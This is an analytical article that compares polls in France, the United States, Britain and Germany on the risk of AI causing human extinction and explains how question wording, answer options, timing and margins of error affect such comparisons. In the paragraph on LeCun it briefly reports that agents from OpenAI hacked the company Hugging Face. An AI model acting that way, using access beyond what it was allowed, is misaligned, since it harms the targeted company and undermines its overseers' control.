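# Is French Opinion on AI Catastrophe Distinctive? Polls and Signatures Compared with the United States, Britain and Germany

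## The claim that France dismisses AI catastrophe, and how polls can test it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity. The idea is decades old, but it entered ordinary politics only in 2023, when hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, with such dangers high on the agenda. France hosted the February 2025 summit in Paris and devoted it largely to innovation and investment. That contrast and a handful of much-quoted remarks have given the French a reputation for regarding AI catastrophe as science fiction.

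France has a reputation for dismissing AI catastrophe, but most of the evidence concerns a small number of officials and scientists in a country of nearly 70 million people. Pollsters have since asked the French and their neighbours about extinction, so it is possible to check whether the reputation fits the public.

### Who says so, and on what evidence

The most careful version of this claim comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a government that signed international declarations about grave threats from AI while playing down the same threats, and that nearly sank the European Union's AI Act by seeking weaker rules for powerful systems. This account concerns the state. Pouget writes that public and expert opinion in France both "point to caution",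 which runs against the country's reputation for dismissing AI catastrophe.

*Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 forum post by a writer then working with the French government on AI governance, also tries to explain why that government seemed dismissive, which puzzled most people the writer met at AI governance events. Part of the explanation was that the commission advising the government included two known skeptics of catastrophic risk, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, a founder of the Paris AI company Mistral. But other countries have such skeptics too. The writer thought France lacked prominent people raising the alarm, and put the whole French AI safety community at about 20 people. If that is right, some of the apparent disbelief in France came from a shortage of people voicing concern.

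The Paris summit intensified the complaint that France dismisses AI catastrophe. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the event, for setting the tone by dismissing existential risks (the wider term for extinction and comparable disasters) as "science fiction". According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, delegates heard the same dismissal from the opening address on. Another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes the summit as a setback for global AI risk management. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford objected that the organizers had moved the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of the dangers, to a side event, and predicted that France would regret it. These critics are advocating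 a position, but Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), a news report, describes a similar mood.

Bouverot's recorded remarks are milder than the summaries of them. On 5 February 2025, she told deputies at a hearing that training and experimentation would demystify AI and reduce fears about it, and that AI is a concrete tool, not science fiction (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). The science fiction remark was about the technology itself, not the risk of extinction. Around the time of the summit, The News, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted her as saying, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks." She had also said in an interview before the summit that there was no evidence of AI escaping human control, which is closer to the critics' account of her views.

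The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, addressed the question at greater length in *AI* (2024). It wrote that people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it: "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity." It likened the fear to old fears of trains and electric light, and joked that the extinction of mankind would be "no mean feat". Later, in a more serious tone, it wrote that the prospect of an AI that surpasses and threatens humans is "still hypothetical", may never materialize, and cannot be the only concern of policy. It still called for vigilance and for a national capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems.

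In *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report Executive Summary*, French opponents of the commission attacked its mockery and accused its members of confusing two documents. They were right about the confusion. The commission's passage describes the 2023 statement on extinction, but its footnote cites an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. The commission was less dismissive of extinction risk than its reputation suggests. In early 2024, it rejected extinction as a present danger but left it open as a future one.

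LeCun is the French skeptic whom foreigners quote most readily. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom are now deeply worried about AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed that year's incidents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on leaky and badly designed test environments. Eleven days later, he again called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development, as 박 (2026) reported from Seoul in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Yet he also told Forlini that warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had left the public terrified, so his skepticism is poor evidence that the public shares it.

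Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create Apple's voice assistant Siri, belongs on the same list, if only for the title of his 2019 book, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). More political skepticism was easy to find in France in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines. NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in the magazine of the CGT trade union, presents the extinction scenario as a belief that research keeps refuting and that helps technology giants influence regulation. In Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview in the newspaper Libération, Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who works at the French computer science institute Inria, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". But Jordan is American, and LeCun gave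 the Fortune interview in New York, near his company's offices, so nationality and place of work are both loose guides to what counts as a French view.

Some French experts do take AI risks seriously. On 4 December 2026, Jourdin (2026) presented an interview, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, in which Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, warned of major risks if AI develops without guardrails. This is a weak counterexample because major risks need not mean extinction, but it shows that selected quotations could portray France as either dismissive of AI catastrophe or worried about it.

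### Three claims in one

"The French dismiss AI catastrophe" can mean that the French public doubts the risk, that it wants less done about the risk than other publics do, or that French scientists and public figures doubt the risk. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

People can easily want action on AI without believing it could cause catastrophe, or believe it could without wanting action. A bank clerk in Lyon may think extinction absurd and still want AI development slowed because of jobs, schools or electricity. Someone else may think extinction quite possible and still want France to press ahead because they expect the Americans and the Chinese not to stop. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports a poll in which only 8 percent of the French wanted AI development in France and Europe to speed up. That result is evidence of what the public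 wants done, but it doesn't show how many of the other 92 percent have extinction in mind, if any do.

The commentators' evidence is almost entirely about scientists and public figures, including government officials. Extending it to "the French" assumes that the public follows its experts, and there is already reason to doubt that. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62.3 percent of French respondents in a six-country poll of September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Polls of the general public can test the two claims about the public, but not the one about scientists and public figures. The nearest thing to a measure for that claim is the number of French names on risk statements, the public texts that warn of catastrophe from AI or ask for limits because of it. Signature counts are hard to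 interpret, because a missing name may belong to a skeptic or to someone who was never asked to sign.

### How the polls are made

Four companies matter most for the comparison. Ifop, founded in 1938, is the oldest polling company in France. Ipsos, a multinational based in Paris, often runs the same questionnaire in many countries at once. YouGov, a British company, recruits its own online panels in Europe, America and elsewhere. Public First, a London research consultancy, ran the six-country poll of September 2026 for the news organization Politico.

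Most polls of this sort use an online quota panel. The polling company keeps a large pool of volunteers who answer questionnaires for small rewards. It invites some of them and fills quotas until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. It then usually weights the answers so that people from underrepresented groups count for slightly more. For a probability sample, the pollster instead draws at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as all postal addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. This is slower and far more expensive, and many of the people selected refuse to answer, but random selection lets statisticians estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by chance.

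Nobody knows how well a panel of volunteers represents the public. Quotas can match the panel to the French population on age and rural residence, but they do not match it on interest in technology. People who fill in online surveys for vouchers may well be more comfortable with computers than the general population, which could affect their answers about AI. A larger sample does not solve this problem. The government's AI commission received 6,917 responses to an online consultation, several times as many as a usual poll, but cautioned that the participants were not fully representative because more men than women had replied.

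A poll's sponsor rarely interferes with the counting, but it can choose the subject, the wording, the order of the questions and the week of the fieldwork, and it decides which result to headline. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) covers a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries that Gallup carried out for Microsoft, which sells AI. The 8 percent poll was carried out by OpinionWay for CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that campaigns for awareness of the risks. Neither sponsor is neutral, so it is sensible to read the full question before the headline. Comparisons between countries are somewhat less vulnerable to this bias, because if a sponsor's wording raises the figures similarly in France and Germany, the levels are wrong but the gap between the countries may still be accurate.

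How a poll handles "don't know" answers can affect its results as much as the wording of the question. 罗 (2026), in *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显*, reported for the Xinhua news agency on a poll by the French company Elabe that asked 1,503 adults whether AI was first of all a threat or an opportunity. Threat was chosen by 54 percent and opportunity by 45 percent, which leaves about 1 percent for everyone else. If a fifth of the sample had chosen a "don't know" option and the rest had split in the same proportion, the threat figure would have been about 44 percent and the opportunity figure about 36, so the majority would have disappeared without any change in opinion. One remedy when comparing two polls is to recalculate both using only the people who gave an opinion. This works as long as the undecided lean no particular way, which may not be true, so the share of "don't know" answers should be reported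 with any percentages being compared.

### The margin, and the test

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little. The margin of error measures how far chance alone could move a result, usually at 95 percent confidence. This means that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a share near 50 percent in a sample of 1,000 people, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points.

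That is the figure newspapers print, and it is the wrong one for comparing two countries, because both samples can miss. The variance of a sample share is p(1−p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people. For two separate samples the variances add. The square root of the sum is the standard error of the difference, and 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin for the difference is therefore

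1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

with p₁ and n₁ for one country and p₂ and n₂ for the other. Two countries near 50 percent with 1,000 respondents each give a margin of about 4.4 points. A three-point gap between France and Britain in such a poll means nothing by itself.

In an Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA in May and June 2023, cited by the AI commission, 68 percent of the French and 74 percent of Americans thought that AI development should pause. The survey covered 19,000 members of the public in 15 countries, or about 1,270 per country if Ipsos spread them evenly. For samples of that size, the formula gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference between two countries, so the six-point gap exceeds it. By this measure the French were less likely than Americans to want a pause, though more than two thirds of them did.

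The formula understates the uncertainty of an online quota panel because it assumes random selection and measures only random sampling error. If French panelists view technology differently from the French public, a larger sample won't correct the resulting error. Some of this error cancels in a comparison if the American panel leans the same way, but it may not. Weighting also adds noise. If it increases the variance by half, which is not unusual, the 4.4-point margin becomes 5.4 points. Respondents in different countries also read different translations, which can affect their answers. The calculated margin is therefore best treated as a minimum that a gap between countries must exceed before it deserves attention.

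France counts as distinctive if it differs from the United States, Britain and Germany in the same direction, on the same question, by more than the margin, and in the results of more than one pollster. The direction must be the same because a country above Germany and below the United States is in the middle of the group, however large the two gaps are. The question must be the same because small changes in wording can move an answer by more than any national difference. A second pollster is needed because the first one's panel or translation may have produced the gap. The AXA figures fall well short of this standard because they show a gap larger than the margin with only one country, from one pollster, on a question about pausing.

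The test is strict enough that, with samples of 1,000, it would usually miss a real difference of two or three points. If France fails the test, it may still differ slightly from its neighbours, but hardly by enough to support a reputation for dismissing AI catastrophe.

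## Telling apart the questions pollsters ask about extinction

Americans can look much less worried about extinction than the French, or more worried, depending on which American poll is compared with the French figure of 62.3 percent for at least a moderate risk. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

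The 46-point gap between the two American polls almost certainly comes from their different questions, not from a swing in opinion over one summer. Some pollsters ask how concerned people are about extinction, and others ask how likely they think it is. Some offer a list of dangers to choose from, and a few leave a blank space where respondents can write "AI" if they think of it. The same person can honestly sound frightened in one of these polls and unbothered in another.

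### Concern and likelihood

YouGov has the longest-running American question on concern about extinction from AI. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, and the combined figure of 46 percent was reported around the world. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens the question in late June 2025, 43 percent were concerned.

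A poll that asks how "concerned" people are about extinction doesn't show whether they are judging how likely it is or how bad it would be. Two people who both think the chance is tiny can reasonably give different answers. One says "not very" because extinction is so unlikely, while the other says "very" because the end of the human race would be so bad. The poll then counts them on opposite sides, even though they agree about the probability.

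A second YouGov poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023, shows that likelihood and concern can differ widely. YouGov asked how likely each of nine possible causes of extinction was and how concerned people were about it. While 62 percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42 percent were concerned about it, perhaps because believers see little point in worrying. The figures for AI were close, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern. This suggests that the choice of question made little difference for AI in America in 2023, but it might matter in other countries, where people may feel differently about a danger they think just as likely.

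Naming a danger seems to create some of the concern about it. Early in the same poll, before it named any cause, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The second figure should never be larger, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race ought to be worried about its end. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one that includes it. In a 2026 survey, YouGov found 41 percent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than were worried about AI that spring, although AI is a technology. This gap is also the reverse of what logic requires, though it is small enough to be chance.

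Likelihood questions are clearer, since respondents at least have to give an estimate, but the estimate needs a time frame. In the April 2023 poll, 18 percent of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51 percent thought so when the period was a thousand years. If the question gives no time frame, each respondent has to assume one.

Results also depend on the level of risk the question asks about. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent chose "likely". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, in the same September poll that produced the French 62.3 percent. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that surveys the public about catastrophic risks, cited its own earlier American study, in which the median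 respondent gave AI about a 15 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, though the most common answer was around 1 percent. Someone who believes in a 15 percent chance should say no to "likely" but could easily say yes to "moderate risk". A large part of the public may likewise see at least a moderate risk without thinking extinction likely.

Headlines rarely distinguish between seeing a risk and fearing it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported the September answers about risk as terror, although people who call a risk moderate have not said that they are terrified or even worried.

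### Lists and blank spaces

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to choose from a list up to three items that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, then climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26 and a meteor or asteroid with 22. Sixteen percent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence".

This is the clearest evidence of how much the type of question matters. Less than seven weeks earlier, the same company had polled a sample of nearly the same size from the same panel and found 43 percent concerned about AI ending the human race. The answers differ by 27 points because a person can be concerned about all nine dangers but can choose only three.

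A ranking question therefore measures concern about AI relative to other threats, and concern about those threats differs between groups. In the August poll, 12 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans chose AI. That gap is within the margin of error after accounting for weighting, but it runs opposite to what polls find when they ask about AI alone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives. Climate change probably explains the difference, since 56 percent of Democrats used one of their three choices on it and only 12 percent of Republicans did. Similarly, if the French worry more about the climate than Americans do, a ranking question could make them seem less worried about AI than they are.

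Even fewer people name AI when they aren't given a list to choose from. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write in blank boxes the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. After weighting, an estimated 9 percent of Britons would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Rethink Priorities also cites similar work by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of the Dutch wrote down AI.

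A year earlier, 17 percent of Britons had picked AI from YouGov's list, compared with the 9 percent who wrote it in Rethink Priorities' blank boxes. The drop is larger than it appears, because most of Rethink Priorities' respondents filled all three boxes, while YouGov's seem to have ticked about two items each. That gave every cause a better chance of being mentioned in the blank version, and climate change did rise by 20 points, but AI fell by almost half. The researchers suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it and feel silly writing it down. The second explanation would matter a good deal in a country where officials call extinction from AI science fiction, because ridicule could suppress the answers without changing the beliefs.

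The researchers also found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although the subject was not in the party's manifesto. They were not sure why, but their best guess was that Reform voters mention climate change less, which leaves them an answer to use on something else.

### Answer options and earlier questions

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or haste. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and it inflates agreement in polls that ask people to agree or disagree. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) gave 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over a set of such statements, some of them favourable to AI. While 41 percent agreed that they were afraid of AI and 48 percent that they would rather avoid it, only 27 percent agreed that it would improve their lives. Agreement bias alone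 would have produced more agreement with the favourable statements. A poll with a single statement, such as "AI threatens humanity", doesn't allow this check. The words "if at all" in YouGov's concern question have a similar purpose, since "how concerned are you?" on its own suggests that there is something to be concerned about.

Offering a middle option can change a poll's result as much as asking a different question. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's daily lives. 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, little changed from its March poll. Within days of the March poll's release, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens about AI's effect on their own lives and offered "neither positive nor negative" as an option. Only 28 percent said negative, while 31 percent said positive and 28 percent chose the middle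 option.

Two pollsters asked Americans about much the same thing in the same spring and got results roughly 25 points apart. Leaving out everyone in the middle or without an opinion gives 61 percent negative for Quinnipiac and 47 percent for YouGov, which closes about half the gap. The rest may come from the blunter phrase "more harm than good". GovAI, a research group on AI governance, likewise found in its review *What does the public think about AI* that surveys can differ on whether the American and British publics seem more concerned than optimistic.

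Earlier questions ought to affect answers too, though the evidence here suggests less of an effect than one might expect. YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about a pause in AI development, with a mention of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. Critics on social media objected that this primed people to be afraid. In response, YouGov's second poll moved the pause question after the extinction questions, dropped the one about intelligence, listed AI alongside eight other dangers and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. The result was again 46 percent.

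Two of these changes may have cancelled each other out, but a strong order effect would probably still have shown in the results. In spring 2026 YouGov put the question last of the thirty it published, after a long list of harms from deepfakes to weapons, and the result was still 45 percent.

Responses to the pause question were less stable. Support was 69 percent in the first poll and, about a week later, 61 percent among the third of the second sample who saw the same wording. Chance could account for about five points of the fall, or nearly seven after weighting. The question's new position may explain some of it, as may timing, because the first poll came out just after a famous open letter had called for a pause. YouGov gave the other two thirds different wordings, one with no arguments and one with arguments on both sides, and found 57 and 60 percent in support. It concluded that the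 wording had little effect, but with about 330 people per version, the poll would usually have missed a true difference of five points.

### Wording and time

Opinion changes over time, and measuring the change requires asking the same question each time. YouGov's figure for concern among Americans was 46 percent in April 2023. YouGov (2023) found 43 percent among 1,989 adults that November. The figure fell to 37 percent in March 2025, then rose to 43 percent that June and 45 percent in spring 2026. It stayed within nine points of its starting level over those three years, despite much stronger AI models and many public warnings. The six-point rise in spring 2025 is the fastest change in the series, and it only just exceeds the margin of error for comparing two samples the size of the November 2023 one.

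Although the total was steady, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to the 61 percent mentioned above, while concern among conservatives slipped from 45 to 44 percent.

In Britain, YouGov has repeated the ranking question instead. YouGov (2023) reports that 5 percent of Britons chose robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in the early summer of 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction. AI was the only cause chosen by a larger share in 2023 than in 2022. Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI rose by 20 points over roughly the same period, to 64 percent. Although more Britons saw AI as a likely cause of extinction, the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10 percent.

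News can shift answers to such a question much faster. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found that 61 percent did, while the figures for every other cause were effectively unchanged. That rise of 18 points in a matter of weeks took a war in Europe, so it is a useful upper guide to how far a shock can move answers to a fixed question.

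A week of headlines can also barely change poll answers. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* came out during the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, when British newspapers were full of warnings about humanity's survival. It found that 18 percent of Britons said they thought first of such risks when AI came up, compared with 17 percent a few months earlier.

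September 2026 falls somewhere between these cases. AI company leaders and others issued several warnings within days of one another, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* examined public opinion afterwards. The title gives the direction of the change, but the size of the shift on extinction itself is much less certain. The impact of AI includes jobs, schools and fake news, and people can become more worried about all of those without thinking extinction more likely. On 10 September, YouGov (2026) also asked Britons directly whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question asks about likelihood and offers two opposed answers, so its result cannot be added to the series that runs from 5 to 17 percent.

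American polls from the same weeks give mixed results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews of 18–21 September, also reports a rise in its title, but answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm barely changed between March and September. The warnings probably raised concern on both sides of the Atlantic, by an amount closer to the six points of spring 2025 than to the eighteen of 2022. A six-point rise is still larger than the margin of error for comparing two countries in most polls, so a French survey from August 2026 and a British one from late September would be hard to compare even if the wording were identical.

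### Two American polls from 2026

YouGov's spring poll and Quinnipiac's September poll both asked Americans how concerned they were about AI and human survival, and both offered four degrees of concern. The results were 45 and 73 percent, respectively. Both samples were American, so the 28-point gap shows how much results can differ for reasons other than country.

| | YouGov | Quinnipiac University Poll |
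|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 March–2 April 2026 | Published 30 September 2026 |
| Concerned about what | AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" |
| Very concerned | 18% | 38% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 35% |
| Not very, or not so, concerned | 22% | 14% |
| Not at all concerned | 16% | 11% |
| No opinion | 18% | about 2% |
| Concerned, among those with an opinion | 54% | 74% |

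YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18 percent chose it, while almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll gave an opinion. Counting only people who gave an opinion narrows the gap between the two polls from 28 points to 20.

The polls were also six months apart, with the September warnings coming at the end of that period. The fixed questions suggest allowing about five to ten points for this. A shock as large as the invasion of Ukraine would explain nearly all of the remaining 20 points, but then Quinnipiac's harm question should have jumped too. Even liberals, at 61 percent on YouGov's question, are well below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country.

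Wording and smaller differences in sampling and question order would account for the remaining gap of roughly ten to fifteen points, and wording could easily account for most of it. "Will cause the end" describes an outcome, while "could potentially threaten" describes a possible danger, which a person can worry about while fully expecting humanity to survive. Quinnipiac's phrase can also cover harm done by people using AI. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent of its respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

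A British poll supports this reading. In December 2025, nine months before the warnings, YouGov found 75 percent of British adults concerned that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity". The soft wording produced this high figure even in a quiet month, while YouGov's harder American question has never reached 50 percent. Far fewer Britons had picked AI from a list in 2023 (17 percent) or named it unprompted in 2024 (9 percent).

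The split between the effects of date and wording is rough, and another reader might attribute five points more or less to wording. But the ten to fifteen points attributed to wording here are about double the six-point gap between France and the United States in the AXA survey on pausing AI. If the two polls had come from different countries, those points would have looked like a national difference in opinion.

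### A checklist for comparing two countries

1. Check that both polls ask for the same thing: concern, likelihood, a choice from a list, or an unprompted answer. If they don't, stop there, because no arithmetic will convert one into another.
2. Compare the event and the deadline. "The end of the human race" and "a threat to humanity" are different events, and ten years is not a century.
3. Line up the answers on offer, including any middle option. If only the share of "don't know" differs, leave the undecided out of both results.
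4. For a ranking question, compare the lists and the number of choices allowed. Then see whether some other worry, such as climate change or war, is crowding out AI in one of the countries.
5. Read the questions that came before. A lead-in about profound risks in one country only is a reason for caution, even though YouGov's experience suggests the effect may be small.
6. Make sure the samples represent the same kind of public. Registered voters are older on average than all adults, and in April 2023 Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Frequent users of AI tools were also more concerned than people who never used them, which matters if one poll is online and the other is not.
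7. Look at the dates and at the news between them. Polls from the same fortnight are best. Otherwise, a fixed question repeated in either country gives some idea of how much opinion moved in the meantime.
8. Only then compare the gap with the margin of error for a difference between two samples.

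## Comparing six countries on one extinction question

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First put the same questions about AI to more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries: France, Germany, Spain, Britain, Canada and the United States. Politico commissioned the online poll. In the main question, respondents rated the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity, with answers ranging from no risk to near certainty. The question specified no time frame.

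Asking the same question through the same pollster on the same dates in all six countries avoids most of the problems in comparing polls. Levy (2026) reports in *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* that, of the 2,094 French respondents, 12.2 percent thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 23.5 percent saw a significant risk and 26.6 percent a moderate one. In total, 62.3 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Only 6.3 percent said there was no risk.

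### France and the United States

News outlets have reported the American answers in different ways. The Express Tribune gives 17 percent for almost certain, 20 percent for significant and 26 percent for moderate, from a sample of 2,064. The Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在*, combines the last two into 46 percent for "significant or moderate". The three figures add up to 63 percent, the number in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

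Most English-language reports rounded that 63 percent up to "about two-thirds", while French reports described 62.3 percent as "more than six in ten". The two figures differ by less than one point, but someone who read both descriptions would imagine a gap of about five.

| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | France | United States | France minus US | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
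| Almost certain | 12.2% | 17% | −4.8 | 2.1 |
| Significant | 23.5% | 20% | +3.5 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 26.6% | 26% | +0.6 | 2.7 |
| At least moderate (total) | 62.3% | 63% | −0.7 | 2.9 |
| No risk | 6.3% | 7% | −0.7 | 1.5 |

The last column comes from the formula for two separate samples. For the totals it is

1.96 × √(0.623 × 0.377/2,094 + 0.63 × 0.37/2,064) = 0.029

or 2.9 points, about four times the gap. On the total, the French and the Americans are indistinguishable.

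They do differ on "almost certain". The gap is 4.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The American figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the gap could be as small as 4.3. Public First's stated margin of 2.2 points for the American sample is what simple random selection would give, with no allowance for weighting. If weighting raised the variance by half, the margin for the gap would grow to 2.6 points, still well below 4.3.

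The French were more likely than Americans to choose "significant", the next answer down, which offset most of the difference. That gap is less certain, because weighting would raise its margin of error to about 3.1 points and the unrounded gap could be as small as 3.0. The top two answers together total 35.7 percent in France and 37 percent in the United States, again too close to tell apart.

So the French are less fatalistic than the Americans but no more dismissive, since someone who calls the risk significant instead of almost certain still takes it seriously. "Almost certain" is an extreme answer even by the standards of the people raising the alarm that week. Sputnik reports that two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10 percent.

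The people missing from the table could still include more French doubters. Levy gives no separate French figures for those who saw a small risk and those who gave no opinion, but together they make up 31.4 percent. In the American sample, the two groups were about equal, at 15 percent each. If the French remainder splits evenly too, 22 percent of the French saw little or no risk, the same share that Landymore reports for Americans.

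The split between people with no opinion and people who see little or no risk may differ, though. On two of the poll's other questions, the French were about three points less likely than the Americans to be undecided. If that was also true here, roughly 12 percent of the French had no opinion and 25 or 26 percent saw little or no risk. France would then have three or four points more doubters than the United States, slightly beyond a margin of error of 2.6 points. The poll is compatible with slightly more doubt in France, but it is much harder to reconcile with the French dismissing the whole idea as science fiction.

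### Germany, Spain, Britain and Canada

France looks even less skeptical compared with Germany. Loupia writes that, of the six publics, only the Germans and the Spaniards were clearly less likely to see at least a moderate risk. Levy says the same about both countries but gives no percentages, so we have to work backwards from the margin to the figure that would matter.

With 2,000 Germans and a French total of 62.3 percent, the margin for the difference is about 3.0 points, and it hardly changes if the German total is anywhere from 45 to 59 percent. France would be above Germany by more than chance would explain if the German figure were below about 59.3 percent, or about 58.6 percent with the allowance for weighting. A journalist would be unlikely to write "clearly less likely" about a gap of three or four points, so the German figure is very probably below both thresholds.

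By the same arithmetic, a British figure between roughly 59 and 65 percent would be indistinguishable from France's. Loupia's "only" implies that Britain was not clearly below France, so it could have been level or higher.

On the total, France is level with the United States and above Germany, so it fails the test whatever the British figure is.

The French are less likely than Americans to answer "almost certain", which a defender of the claim might cite. But the claim also requires France to be below Germany on that answer. Markedly fewer Germans see a real risk, so this is possible only if an unusually large share of those who do are at the top of the scale.

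### Two German polls as a check

If Germans really are less likely to believe in extinction risk, other pollsters should find something similar. The most comparable German survey is from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, whose members include companies that sell AI. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release of 10 November, reports that just under half of Germans fear AI could wipe out humanity, 92 percent want an emergency off switch for all AI systems, and a majority still see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

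Bitkom's figure of just under half is some 13 points below the French 62.3 percent, which fits the Public First ranking. This is weak evidence, because Bitkom reports fear while Public First asked about the size of a risk, and the earlier comparison of two American polls suggested that wording alone can move results by ten to fifteen points. The surveys were also about two months apart. An industry association has little to gain from exaggerating fear of its members' products, so the extinction figure is unlikely to be inflated on purpose. The 92 percent support for an off switch is less informative, since people can easily favour one without believing that anyone will ever need it.

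The second poll's fieldwork overlapped almost exactly with Public First's. YouGov questioned 2,161 eligible German voters on 11–14 September for a policy briefing from the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. As the Protestant news agency epd reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), 64 percent supported temporarily halting development of especially powerful AI systems if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be adequately controlled. Twenty percent did not, and 17 percent didn't know.

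This 64 percent and the 48.3 percent of French people who wanted a pause in the Public First poll are answers to different questions, so the gap doesn't show that Germans are more alarmed. German respondents had to imagine that experts seriously doubt the risks are under control, and then say whether to stop. French respondents chose without that condition. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still say yes to the German question, particularly since "risks" could mean job losses or cyberattacks.

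The two German results can both be right, because a public may be relatively doubtful about extinction and still want a halt when specialists are worried. *Umfrage* (2026), on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten, reports a third German poll from that month. A large majority told the pollster Forsa that misuse of AI endangers democracy, but this result does not measure views on extinction.

### What people want done, and whether they trust the warnings

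The remaining Public First questions bear on whether the French want less done about the risk than other publics do.

| Answer | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development of more advanced AI | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue, for the benefits | 33.4% | 31% |
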